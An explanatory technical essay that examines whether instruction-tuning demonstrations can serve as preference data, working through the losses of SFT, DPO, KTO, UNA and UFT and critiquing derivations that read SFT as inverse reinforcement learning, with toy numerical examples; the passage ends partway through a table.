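# Instruction-tuning data used as preference data: what a single fine-tuning objective learns from demonstrations and from mixtures

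## Demonstrations, preferences and the proposal to train on both with one loss

A freshly pretrained language model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains it further so that it answers, and developers usually do this in two rounds. The first uses demonstrations, which are prompts each paired with one good answer for the model to imitate. The second uses preference data, in which a person or another model has judged the answers. Each round has its own loss function (the number that training reduces).

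Some researchers want to merge the separate rounds of training on demonstrations and preferences. Since a demonstration is a good answer, they treat it as an answer with full marks, so a loss that works on scored answers also works on demonstrations. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025) present the simplest form of this idea in *UFT*, short for Unified Fine-Tuning.

### Three ways to record an answer

Take an invented prompt: "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" A dataset might hold any of these records for it.

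| Record | What it holds besides the prompt |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | "Cold makes the starch crystallise sooner, which firms the crumb. Keep bread at room temperature, or freeze it." |
| Preference pair | Chosen: "The starch recrystallises faster in the cold, so use a bread bin." Rejected: "The fridge dries it out." |
| Scored response | "Because of the starch." Helpfulness 2, correctness 3, coherence 4, each out of 4 |

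The demonstration contains no judgement. Someone put it in the dataset, so presumably someone thought it good, but good compared with what? The pair has an order and no level: both answers could be excellent, or both dreadful. Only the score has a level, and then only if the raters apply the same scale to every prompt. (A thumbs up or down is a score with two values.)

Turning scores into pairs is easy but wastes data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people score two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To make pairs, they labeled the more helpful response "chosen" and discarded ties, which left 7,221 pairs from a training split of roughly 10,100 prompts. This removed more than a quarter of the prompts, and the pairs don't record how far apart the scores were. Cai, Song and colleagues (2023),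 in *ULMA*, point to a worse case, a dataset of adversarial dialogues that can't be turned into pairs at all because each prompt has only one response.

Going from a demonstration to a score is harder, because somebody has to supply a number that nobody measured.

### The two standard losses

Write x for the prompt, y for a response, π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a demonstration minimises

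−log π(y | x) = −Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where the yᵢ are the tokens of the response. Each term is large when the model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. No other response appears in the formula. Probabilities sum to one, so raising this response must lower others, but the loss is the same whichever ones go down.

Preference learning starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 device for analysing paired comparisons, supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that people pick y₁ over y₂ with probability

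p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Rewards of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance of choosing the first response. So do rewards of 12 and 11. Pairs therefore fix the reward only up to an offset, and the offset can be different for every prompt. As Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note in the HelpSteer2 paper, a response with reward 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with reward 2 on another.

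Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits such a reward to the pairs and then trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over responses that the model produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over those responses, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference. The penalty is there because the reward is only trustworthy near the responses used to fit it, and because without the penalty the model can collapse onto one high-reward answer.

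### The implicit reward

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method (DPO) on it. The best model for a given reward r is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

In words: take the reference probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the total comes back to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

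r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The implicit reward is the first term on the right, computed for the model being trained, and it depends on only two probabilities. At β = 0.1, a response whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 gains 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters. If training makes each of 300 tokens 1% more likely, the log-ratio is about 3 and the implicit reward is about 0.3.

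On a demonstration, the log-ratio is exactly the amount by which the SFT loss has fallen since training began. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it in nearly those terms, as a decrease in surprisal. Ordinary SFT therefore raises the implicit reward of its demonstrations even though it has no explicit reward objective, but whether this quantity should be called a reward is a separate question.

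Z(x) sums over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can compute it for a real model. In a toy case with two possible answers, suppose the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the true rewards are 1 and 0. Then Z is 1.86, and the best model gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Both are lower than the true rewards by 0.62, which is log Z, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

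DPO uses only that difference. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. Put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, with y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, and the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the derivation in this form. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that using the bare log-ratio as the reward loses no generality. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same best model, and each family of equivalent rewards has a member for which Z(x) = 1, which is the log-ratio. The proof covers comparisons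 between responses to the same prompt, which a demonstration does not include.

### Labels that come one at a time

KTO (Ethayarajh et al.) trains on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. It borrows from prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The loss falls as σ(β(log-ratio − z₀)) rises for a desirable response, or as σ(β(z₀ − log-ratio)) rises for an undesirable one. The reference point z₀ represents the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Sampling responses to measure this divergence would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios and setting a negative average to zero.

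This estimates a KL divergence using responses deliberately taken from other prompts. The UFT paper wrongly describes it as estimating Z(x) from several responses to the same prompt. The estimate does play a somewhat similar role to Z(x), as a baseline against which a single response can count as high or low. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀ from an otherwise identical run, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 53.5% to 49.5%. They say that one can set z₀ to zero if SFT on the same desirable responses has come first, but that the estimate is necessary otherwise.

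*UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) drops β log Z(x), uses the log-ratio alone as the implicit reward, and trains the model so that this reward matches a given explicit one, for instance by minimising the squared difference. A thumbs up counts as 1, a thumbs down as 0, and a rating is rescaled to a number between them. For pairs, the method reduces to DPO. Its advantage is that one framework can accept all of these kinds of feedback.

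UNA justifies using the bare log-ratio as the special case Z(x) = 1. This is correct, and when the appendix lets the offset vary with the prompt, it recovers DPO's formula, including the normalising term. But human ratings need not satisfy Z(x) = 1. In the toy prompt, if the bare log-ratios had to equal the scores 1 and 0, the first answer would need a probability of 0.5 × e, or about 1.36, which is impossible. A least-squares fit to the two scores gives about 0.66, whereas the RLHF objective with the same rewards has its optimum at 0.73. UNA puts both rewards on a common scale before comparing them, which changes the arithmetic, but a single rescaling for the whole dataset cannot supply an offset that differs from prompt to prompt.

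So the missing term is harmless when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt, but it can matter when the loss fits each answer to an absolute target, as it does with a scored demonstration.

### Datasets and benchmarks

Three datasets recur in the experiments. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million dialogues between two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user. It has no human queries and no ratings, so it is demonstration data. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 is much smaller, but at least three people scored each response.

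The benchmarks measure quite different things.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit | A program checks whether the response complies |
| TruthfulQA | Tell true answers from common falsehoods | In the "mc2" version, the share of probability on the true options |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems in mathematics | The final number must match |
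| AlpacaEval | Answer mostly simple, single requests | A judge model compares the answer with a baseline's; the length-controlled version corrects for the judge's taste for long answers |
| MT-Bench | Handle a request with several requirements, then a follow-up | A judge model gives a mark out of 10 |

On the mc2 version of TruthfulQA, the model assigns probabilities to ready-made answers instead of writing its own, so a gain there may not show up in conversation. Cui and colleagues included TruthfulQA questions in the UltraFeedback prompts, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may already have seen test questions.

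### A score of 1 for every demonstration

UFT assigns each demonstration a score of r = 1, combines the demonstrations with the scored responses, and trains on all of them with UNA's loss. A demonstration is then indistinguishable from a response that raters gave the top score. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce, who also wrote the UNA paper, proposed UFT because, they argue, a separate preference round erodes abilities that the model learned from demonstrations.

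They say they chose 1 because demonstrations are of high quality, "typically labeled by experts in the field". But their own demonstrations came from UltraChat, where ChatGPT wrote the answers and nobody graded them. UltraChat is also no longer an especially strong instruction dataset. In a comparison in *SmolLM2* (2025), a newer one largely surpasses it on IFEval and MT-Bench.

HelpSteer2's ratings give a sense of how high a score of 1 is. The UNA paper combines them as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, which has a maximum of 7.6. The dataset's average ratings give 5.87, or 0.77 of the maximum. The merged file gives every UltraChat answer a 1, which on this scale is well above the typical response that people read and scored. That may be fair for many of the answers, but the 1 is based on where they came from and is little evidence of their quality.

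Single-stage training can also treat demonstrations and individually labelled responses differently, as Cai and colleagues had proposed more than a year earlier. In their method, ULMA, good examples get the plain SFT loss with no pull towards the reference model, and only the negative ones, which may be noisy, get the KL term. Cai and colleagues argue that a helpful model should put most of its probability on the demonstrated answer, while a harmless one has to keep all bad answers unlikely without overfitting to any particular one. UFT applies the pull towards the reference model to every example and presents this as an advantage over SFT.

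UFT also uses a different reference model. In the usual DPO pipeline, the reference is the model after SFT, which already answers questions. UFT has no earlier SFT stage, so its reference is the pretrained model, and the implicit reward of a demonstration has to account for the whole change from continuing text to answering questions.

Whether the proposal works depends on three questions that the formulas above don't settle. The first is whether a demonstration with no worse answer beside it carries a usable reward, or only the information that this answer was in the file. The second is how much the mixture matters. The loss averages over whatever rows it gets, and Wang and colleagues combined the same 20,000 scored responses with anywhere from 16,000 to 260,000 demonstrations, so a model would learn quite different things from these mixtures. The third is whether treating the two kinds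 of data alike produces a better model than training on them in turn. It could help if it stops the preference round from undoing what the model learned from demonstrations, but it could also do harm by ranking mediocre demonstrations above carefully rated answers.

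## Derivations that find a reward in demonstrations, and what they leave undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, without any comparisons, by finding a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal. Researchers have used it to predict what taxi drivers will do and to plan the footsteps of four-legged robots. Several recent papers argue that ordinary SFT is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. If so, every set of demonstrations implies some reward.

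To check the argument on a toy example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The only demonstration is response 1, and nobody has judged responses 2 or 3.

### Matching the expert's distribution

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start by treating imitation as a matching problem. Let π_E be the distribution of responses that the expert would write. The model should come close to π_E without going far from the reference model:

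minimise D_f(π ‖ π_E) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Older imitation methods include a bonus for randomness. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University replaced it with a KL penalty because spreading probability over the whole vocabulary could damage what the model learned in pretraining. They work token by token, but a derivation over whole responses is easier to follow and leads to the same loss.

D_f is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. It takes the ratio u = π(y | x)/π_E(y | x) for each response, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the results under π_E. Choosing f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

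The reward enters through a standard identity. A convex curve is the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie below it, so

f(u) = max over t of [tu − f*(t)],

where f*, the convex conjugate of f, sets how low the line of slope t has to sit. Substitute this for f, write r for −t, and swap the order of minimum and maximum, which the convexity of the problem permits. Apart from an overall sign, the matching problem becomes a search for a reward:

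minimise over r: E_E[f*(−r)] + max over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The part in braces is the RLHF objective. Its solution is the π_r given earlier, and its maximum value is β log Z(x). For total variation, Wang and colleagues take f*(t) = t, so the first term is simply −E_E[r]. Now substitute r = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel, which leaves

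maximise E_E[β log π(y | x) − β log π_ref(y | x)].

This is the average implicit reward of the demonstrations. The first term is the SFT objective multiplied by β. The second term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT learns an implicit reward of the same form as DPO's, but without the restraint that the KL penalty was supposed to provide. As a substitute, they suggest lowering the learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶, and they report better models after DPO.

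### The bound that goes missing

The step f*(t) = t is valid only for t between −½ and ½, according to the table of conjugates in *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), which Wang and colleagues cite. At t = 1, for example, the conjugate is the upper limit of u − ½|u − 1| over all u. This expression is 1 at u = 1 and 51 at u = 101, and it keeps growing, so f*(1) is infinite. The same restriction appears in *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), an imitation method that the Fudan derivation draws on. In its list of penalties and divergences, total variation is the one paired with rewards confined to a fixed range.

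The general proof by Wang and colleagues restricts r to the range that f* allows, but the step that produces SFT omits this restriction. Simply restoring it wouldn't work, because the implicit reward is unbounded. A response's log-ratio falls towards −∞ as its probability falls towards 0.

The toy prompt shows the difference when β = 1 and the expert always writes response 1. If the rewards must stay between −½ and ½, the best reward is ½ for response 1 and −½ for the other two, and the best model gives response 1 a probability of 0.40. SFT on the same demonstration has no such limit and pushes the probability towards 1. The size of this gap depends on β. At β = 0.1 the bounded solution gives response 1 a probability of 0.9998, which for most purposes is the same as SFT's. The two problems are still different, and the bounded one gives responses 2 and 3 equal rewards, which is what we would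 want when nobody has compared them.

The link between SFT and inverse reinforcement learning still holds, but for a different reason. The formula f*(t) = t with no limits on t belongs to a different f, which is 0 at u = 1 and infinite everywhere else, so it allows only an exact match with the expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) had already proved the general result that, with no penalty or limit on the reward, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives a policy that matches the expert exactly. A policy is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. The rewards then act as Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match, one for each possible action. This also explains more simply why the reference term vanishes. If the model has to equal π_E, a penalty for leaving π_ref can't change the answer.

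Ho and Ermon did not recommend exact matching. In practice, the sample of the expert's behaviour is finite and most possible actions never occur in it, so an exact match rules them out purely for lack of data. The same happens to responses 2 and 3, whose implicit rewards go to −∞ with enough SFT even though nobody has found anything wrong with them.

SFT can also be derived without mentioning rewards. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimises KL(π_E ‖ π) over whole responses. This divergence equals a constant minus E_E[log π(y | x)], so minimising it is SFT, and no bound is needed. The same loss follows with or without a reward, which suggests that the reward is a way to describe the fitted model rather than extra information in the data.

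Other divergences keep the reference model in the loss. For Pearson χ², f*(t) = t²/4 + t, which Nowozin and colleagues list as valid for every t. A demonstration then contributes r − r²/4, which rises until r = 2 and then falls, so the gradient depends on how far the model has already moved from the reference. Wang and colleagues tried this loss and a similar one as replacements for SFT. Both have a better claim than plain SFT to be derived from the matching problem that Wang and colleagues started with.

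### Log-probabilities as rewards for tokens

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, work with single tokens. Let s be the text so far and a the next token. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from choosing a, including a bonus for keeping later choices random, and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is the value of s. The best policy is then π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A language model's output layer has the same form, with the logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) in place of Q. Since choosing a token appends it to the text, Q also satisfies Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is s with a added.

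Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning adjust the reward in an outer loop and retrain the policy inside it. Garg and colleagues noticed that Q determines both, so IQ-Learn searches over Q alone. Without discounting, and without any penalty on the reward, its objective is

J(Q) = E_E[ Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) ] − E[V(s₀)].

Each term of the sum is the reward of one token that the expert wrote. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) in every term splits the sum into two parts. The first is Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)), which equals Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ). The second is a telescoping sum equal to V(s₀) minus the value at the end of the response. The end value is 0, and V(s₀) cancels against the last term of J. J therefore equals the log-likelihood of the demonstration, so maximising J is SFT.

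This algebra is correct. Li and colleagues use "linear conjugate" to mean that there is no penalty on the reward, which is again the exact-matching case of Ho and Ermon.

For a single token, the same equations give

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The log-probability is therefore the reward plus a difference between two values. Changing a reward in this way is called potential-based shaping, and Li and colleagues rely on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that it leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, suppose a response has two tokens with rewards 0 and 3. If the potential is 1 for the prompt, 2 for the text after the first token, and 0 for the finished response, the shaped rewards are 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. The total drops from 3 to 2, but every response to this prompt loses the same 1, so the best response doesn't change.

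Li and colleagues use this freedom to justify training on log-probabilities directly, which is fair, but it is a problem for the claim in their subtitle that SFT recovers dense rewards, meaning a separate reward for each token. Rewards of 0 and 3, where only the second token matters, explain the expert's behaviour exactly as well as rewards of 1 and 1, where both matter equally. No number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The log-probability is just the member of the family for which V is 0 everywhere, much as the log-ratio in DPO is the member for which Z(x) = 1.

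The reward that Li and colleagues actually train on is also a different one. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a long response tends to have a lower total than a short one, and a model trained to maximise the total would learn to stop early. They correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

This subtraction shifts each response's total by that response's own log-probability under the checkpoint, so it isn't shaping, which shifts the totals of all responses to a prompt equally. An appendix bounds the effect by the gap between the two models' value functions, but the argument assumes that both models are optimal for the same reward, which would make them the same model. The corrected quantity is better understood as an implicit reward in DPO's sense, with the half-trained model as the reference.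 Reinforcement learning on it did improve on plain SFT in the paper's tests, but the equivalence with IQ-Learn doesn't explain the improvement.

### A guarantee that needs a penalty

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem about accuracy. Let ρ_π record how often each token follows each text under the policy π, and ρ_E the same for the expert. Let r_π be the reward that best separates the expert from π, and r* the reward at the saddle point, where neither reward nor policy can improve against the other. Then

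‖r_π − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ) ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖.

They conclude that a model close to the expert's behaviour must also have a reward close to the right one. The constant μ comes from the penalty on the reward, which must be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive μ. The equivalence with SFT has no such penalty, so μ is 0, 1/μ is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Adding a penalty would not fix the argument. The proof also assumes that the policy at the saddle point matches the expert exactly, and Ho and Ermon derive exact matching for a constant penalty. With both a penalty and exact matching, the proof's equations make r* the reward with the smallest penalty, regardless of what the expert did. With a squared penalty, r* would be 0 for every token. Measuring the distance from the saddle-point policy instead of from the expert would repair the inequality. But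 r* would still be the reward that the method settles on, which need not be what the people who wrote the demonstrations cared about.

Penalties on the reward are useful in general. Garg and colleagues state that a strongly convex penalty makes the saddle point unique, and the rewards that IQ-Learn recovered on standard control benchmarks correlated strongly with the true ones. So inverse reinforcement learning can find a sensible reward. But in a control task, actions have consequences that the learner can observe, and these limit which rewards could explain the expert's actions. Text generation lacks this constraint because appending a token only makes the text longer.

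### A reward of 1 divided by the probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, skip inverse reinforcement learning and rewrite the gradient. In reinforcement learning the model samples a response y, and training moves it along ∇log π(y | x) multiplied by the reward. In SFT it moves along ∇log π(y* | x), where y* is the demonstration and nobody samples anything. To express the second in the form of the first, write SFT's update as a sum over all responses with an indicator that is 1 for y* and 0 otherwise, then multiply and divide by π(y | x):

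∇log π(y* | x) = E over y from π of [ 1{y = y*} · (1/π(y | x)) · ∇log π(y | x) ].

On this reading, SFT is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration word for word and 0 for anything else. The reward is weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives the demonstration, so a probability of 0.001 gives a weight of 1,000. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for large, unstable updates and poor generalisation. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the same diagnosis in *GFT* and call the result "gradient explosion".

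The identity is exact, but the diagnosis doesn't follow from it. A response with probability 0.001 turns up on average once in 1,000 samples, so its weight of 1,000 contributes an average of exactly 1 per sample. SFT doesn't sample from the model, so it never applies that weight. In the toy model, SFT raises the logit of the demonstrated response by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.8 when the probability is 0.2 and 0.999 when it is 0.001, so the update is somewhat larger for an unlikely response but nowhere near a thousand times larger.

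As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. The push on the logit is then p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. At p = 0.001, that is about 0.001 instead of 0.999, so a demonstrated token that the model assigns low probability has almost no effect on training. Wu and colleagues report large gains in mathematics and compare the method to imitation from noisy demonstrations, where actions that are hard to fit are more likely to be mistakes. That may be why it helps, but if so, the model's existing probabilities determine which demonstrations are treated as reliable.

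This derivation gives the most limited account of the reward in a demonstration. Wu and colleagues say it serves "solely as a theoretical lens". If 1/π counts as part of the reward, the reward of a fixed text changes whenever the model does; otherwise, a perfect paraphrase of the demonstration gets a reward of 0, the same as gibberish. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstrated path gives no comparative feedback about the alternatives. Their method adds other responses to each prompt and scores them.

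### Every model is optimal for some reward

All of these derivations connect SFT to a reward, and it's tempting to conclude that SFT has therefore learned something about quality. It doesn't follow. Take any model π at all and define r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Then

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = Σ_y π(y | x) = 1,

and the best model for this reward is π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is π. So every model is optimal for its own implicit reward. This includes a model with random weights and a model trained entirely on wrong answers. Garg and colleagues have the same fact in their own terms, since each Q has a corresponding reward.

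The algebra in these derivations would still hold if every demonstration were replaced with a bad answer, because the "expert" in the formulas is whoever produced the data.

Wang and colleagues come close to saying this. They assume that the model at the start of SFT is optimal for some initial reward, and they grant that this reward may differ greatly from the one that matters in real tasks. They argue that SFT then brings it into a reasonable range. The reference model's implicit reward is 0 for every response. Whether SFT makes it reasonable depends on the data and the network, and the equivalence holds either way.

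Demonstrations can determine a reward when there are enough of them for the same prompt. Suppose many experts answer the toy prompt, and 60% write response 1, 30% response 2 and 10% response 3. A model that matches these frequencies has log-ratios of 1.10, 0 and −1.61, which rank all three responses without any comparison data. This still assumes that experts write better answers more often, in the proportions given by the formula for π_r. A typical instruction-tuning dataset has one answer per prompt, so for most prompts there are no frequencies to use.

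### Three responses and one demonstration

If the three logits are free parameters, one SFT step of size 1 on the single demonstration of response 1 raises that response's logit by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It lowers the logits of the other two responses by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows the result and the reward that each derivation assigns if β is 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
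|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the step | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Log-ratio | 0.83 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Log-probability | −0.78 | −1.47 | −1.16 |
| Indicator times 1/π | 2.18 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards put the demonstrated response first, but they rank the other two differently. The log-ratio, the reward in the Fudan derivation, ranks response 2 above response 3. The log-probability, the shaped reward of Li and colleagues before their correction, ranks response 3 above response 2. The policy-gradient reward is the same for both.

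None of these orderings comes from data about responses 2 and 3, because there is no such data. The log-ratio ranks response 2 higher because an SFT step pushes down hardest on responses that were already likely, and the reference model gave response 3 the higher probability. The log-probability ranks response 3 higher because it was already more likely under the reference model. A researcher who infers a reward from this model would get a definite ranking either way, but the ranking depends on whether the assumed objective had a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness. SFT gives the same model in both cases, so the researcher can't determine from the model which objective to assume.

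With only one demonstration, the size of the "reward" also depends on how long the model is trained, because the probabilities of the two undemonstrated responses keep falling and the log-ratios never settle. The log-ratios do settle at fixed values when the data give a frequency for every response.

### The reply from generalisation

One good objection is that a language model's responses share billions of parameters rather than each having a free logit, so a step towards one response also moves the responses that the network represents as similar. Suppose half of any push on response 1 carries over to response 3, and vice versa. The changes in the logits are then 0.55, −0.3 and −0.1, and the log-ratios are about 0.53, −0.32 and −0.12. Response 3 now ranks above response 2. If response 3 is a paraphrase of the demonstration, this ranking is right, and the network reached it without any comparisons.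 Pretraining has taught the network a great deal about which texts resemble each other, and some of what it learned may well track quality.

Li and colleagues illustrate their token reward with a question about the pay of someone who works 45 hours at $10 an hour, with 1.2 times the rate after the first 40 hours. They took a correct solution and changed the overtime factor from 1.2 to 2.2, along with the sums that followed. The reward, computed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, dropped at the wrong digit and barely changed at most other tokens. The wrong final total also scored lower than the right one. This is only one example, which they chose, but the reward dropped at the error without anyone labelling the altered solution as wrong, and the free-logit model could not have done this.

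Wang and colleagues have broader but less direct evidence. They trained four copies of Llama 3 on separate quarters of UltraChat and had each rank steps from solutions to mathematics problems, using an estimate of V computed from the logits. The rankings agreed almost perfectly, and they still correlated positively with those of Zephyr, which has a different base model. This suggests that the ordering doesn't depend on which demonstrations a model saw. The estimate is shaky, however, because adding a constant to all the logits at one point in a text changes the estimate of V there without changing any probability, and so leaves the SFT loss unchanged. Wang and colleagues have to assume that these constants vary little from one text to another. Four copies of one pretrained model would also probably share these constants, along with any mistaken preferences.

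Agreement between models is weaker than agreement with people. The half-alike calculation gives the same numbers if response 3 is a fluent copy of the demonstration with one wrong digit, unless the network has learned to treat that digit as a large difference. The derivations don't show whether it has, so that has to be tested empirically.

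## What the unified loss does with a demonstration scored 1

Unlike plain SFT, UFT assigns each demonstration a quality score. A little calculus shows how that score affects training.

Write d for the log-ratio, measured in nats: a gain of 1 nat multiplies the response's probability by e, or about 2.7. The implicit reward is βd. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce pass it through σ, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and compare the result with the score. It's convenient to call σ(βd) the implied score. For a demonstration the loss is

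(σ(βd) − 1)².

Before training d is 0, so every response in the dataset has an implied score of 0.5.

### SFT with a fading weight

Differentiating the square gives 2(σ − 1), differentiating σ gives σ(1 − σ), and differentiating βd gives β∇log π(y | x), because the reference model is frozen. Multiplied together, they give

2βσ(1 − σ)² · (−∇log π(y | x)).

The part in brackets is the SFT gradient, so on demonstrations alone, UFT is SFT with a positive weight on each response. The weight starts at β/4. At β = 0.01, the value that worked best for Wang and colleagues, it falls to 0.22β once the response has gained 20 nats of log-probability, and to 0.11β once it has gained 100 nats.

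The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long response reaches these points sooner. Suppose training makes every token about 11% more likely, a gain of 0.1 nats each. A 100-token response then gains 10 nats and keeps a weight of 0.24β, while a 1,000-token response gains 100 nats and loses more than half its weight. Averaging over tokens would avoid this. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025), a later method by UNA's first author, tested both the sum and the average as the implicit reward in a related loss, and the sum produced more correct answers.

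The formula depends on how the two scores are compared, which the general UFT loss does not specify. With cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues also tried for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in the UNA paper, the weight would be β(1 − σ), which starts at β/2 and fades more slowly. With a squared difference and no σ, a demonstration would have a stopping point at βd = 1, or d = 100 nats. Wang and colleagues use the version with σ to argue that UFT can replace SFT.

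### The missing KL term

Wang and colleagues report that UFT beats SFT on the same demonstrations. They attribute this to "the KL divergence term", which is supposed to keep the model close to the pretrained model, but the loss contains no such term. In the same section, they note that the loss drives the implicit reward of a demonstration towards positive infinity, which is hard to reconcile with staying close to the pretrained model.

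In the previous section's toy prompt, the reference model gives the demonstrated response a probability of 0.2, the lowest of the three. The UFT loss, like the SFT loss, is lowest when that probability is 1. The KL divergence from the reference is then log 5, or 1.61, the largest possible for any distribution over these three responses. With a real KL penalty (β = 1) and rewards of 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for the others, the optimal probability would be only 0.40, as it was with bounded rewards in that section.

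For long responses, a real penalty would matter even at β = 0.01. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response can gain at most 1/β = 100 nats of log-probability under the RLHF objective. At that point, UFT still raises the demonstration's probability, with a weight of 0.11β.

The reference model affects training because d is measured from it, and d determines when the weight fades. The fading weight makes updates smaller but never reverses their direction, and it does not constrain the model on responses or prompts outside the dataset.

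The β sweep in the UFT paper fits this reading. At β = 0.3, a gain of 20 nats cuts the weight to about a twenty-thousandth of its starting value, which practically ends training on that demonstration. This setting should have kept the model closest to the pretrained one, but at UFT's chosen learning rate it had the lowest average in the sweep on the six older benchmarks, 61.35. The pretrained model averaged 60.93, and UFT at β = 0.01 averaged 64.25.

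If UFT does stay closer to the starting model than SFT, the learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for UFT and 10⁻⁴ for SFT. The initial factor of β/4 on UFT's gradient is only 0.0025, but optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and largely cancel a factor common to all examples. Without that rescaling, the UFT model would hardly have moved. A separate group, Wang and colleagues at Fudan, recommends a lower learning rate in place of the KL term.

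### Responses with a rating

For a response with score s, the loss is (σ(βd) − s)², and the push on its log-probability is

2β(s − σ)σ(1 − σ),

upward when positive. At the start this is β(s − 0.5)/2. The table gives the push in units of β, for β = 0.01.

| Score | At the start | After a gain of 50 nats | After a gain of 100 nats | Gain at which the push is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every demonstration) | +0.25 | +0.18 | +0.11 | none |
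| 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.06 | +0.007 | 110 nats |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0 nats |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −110 nats |

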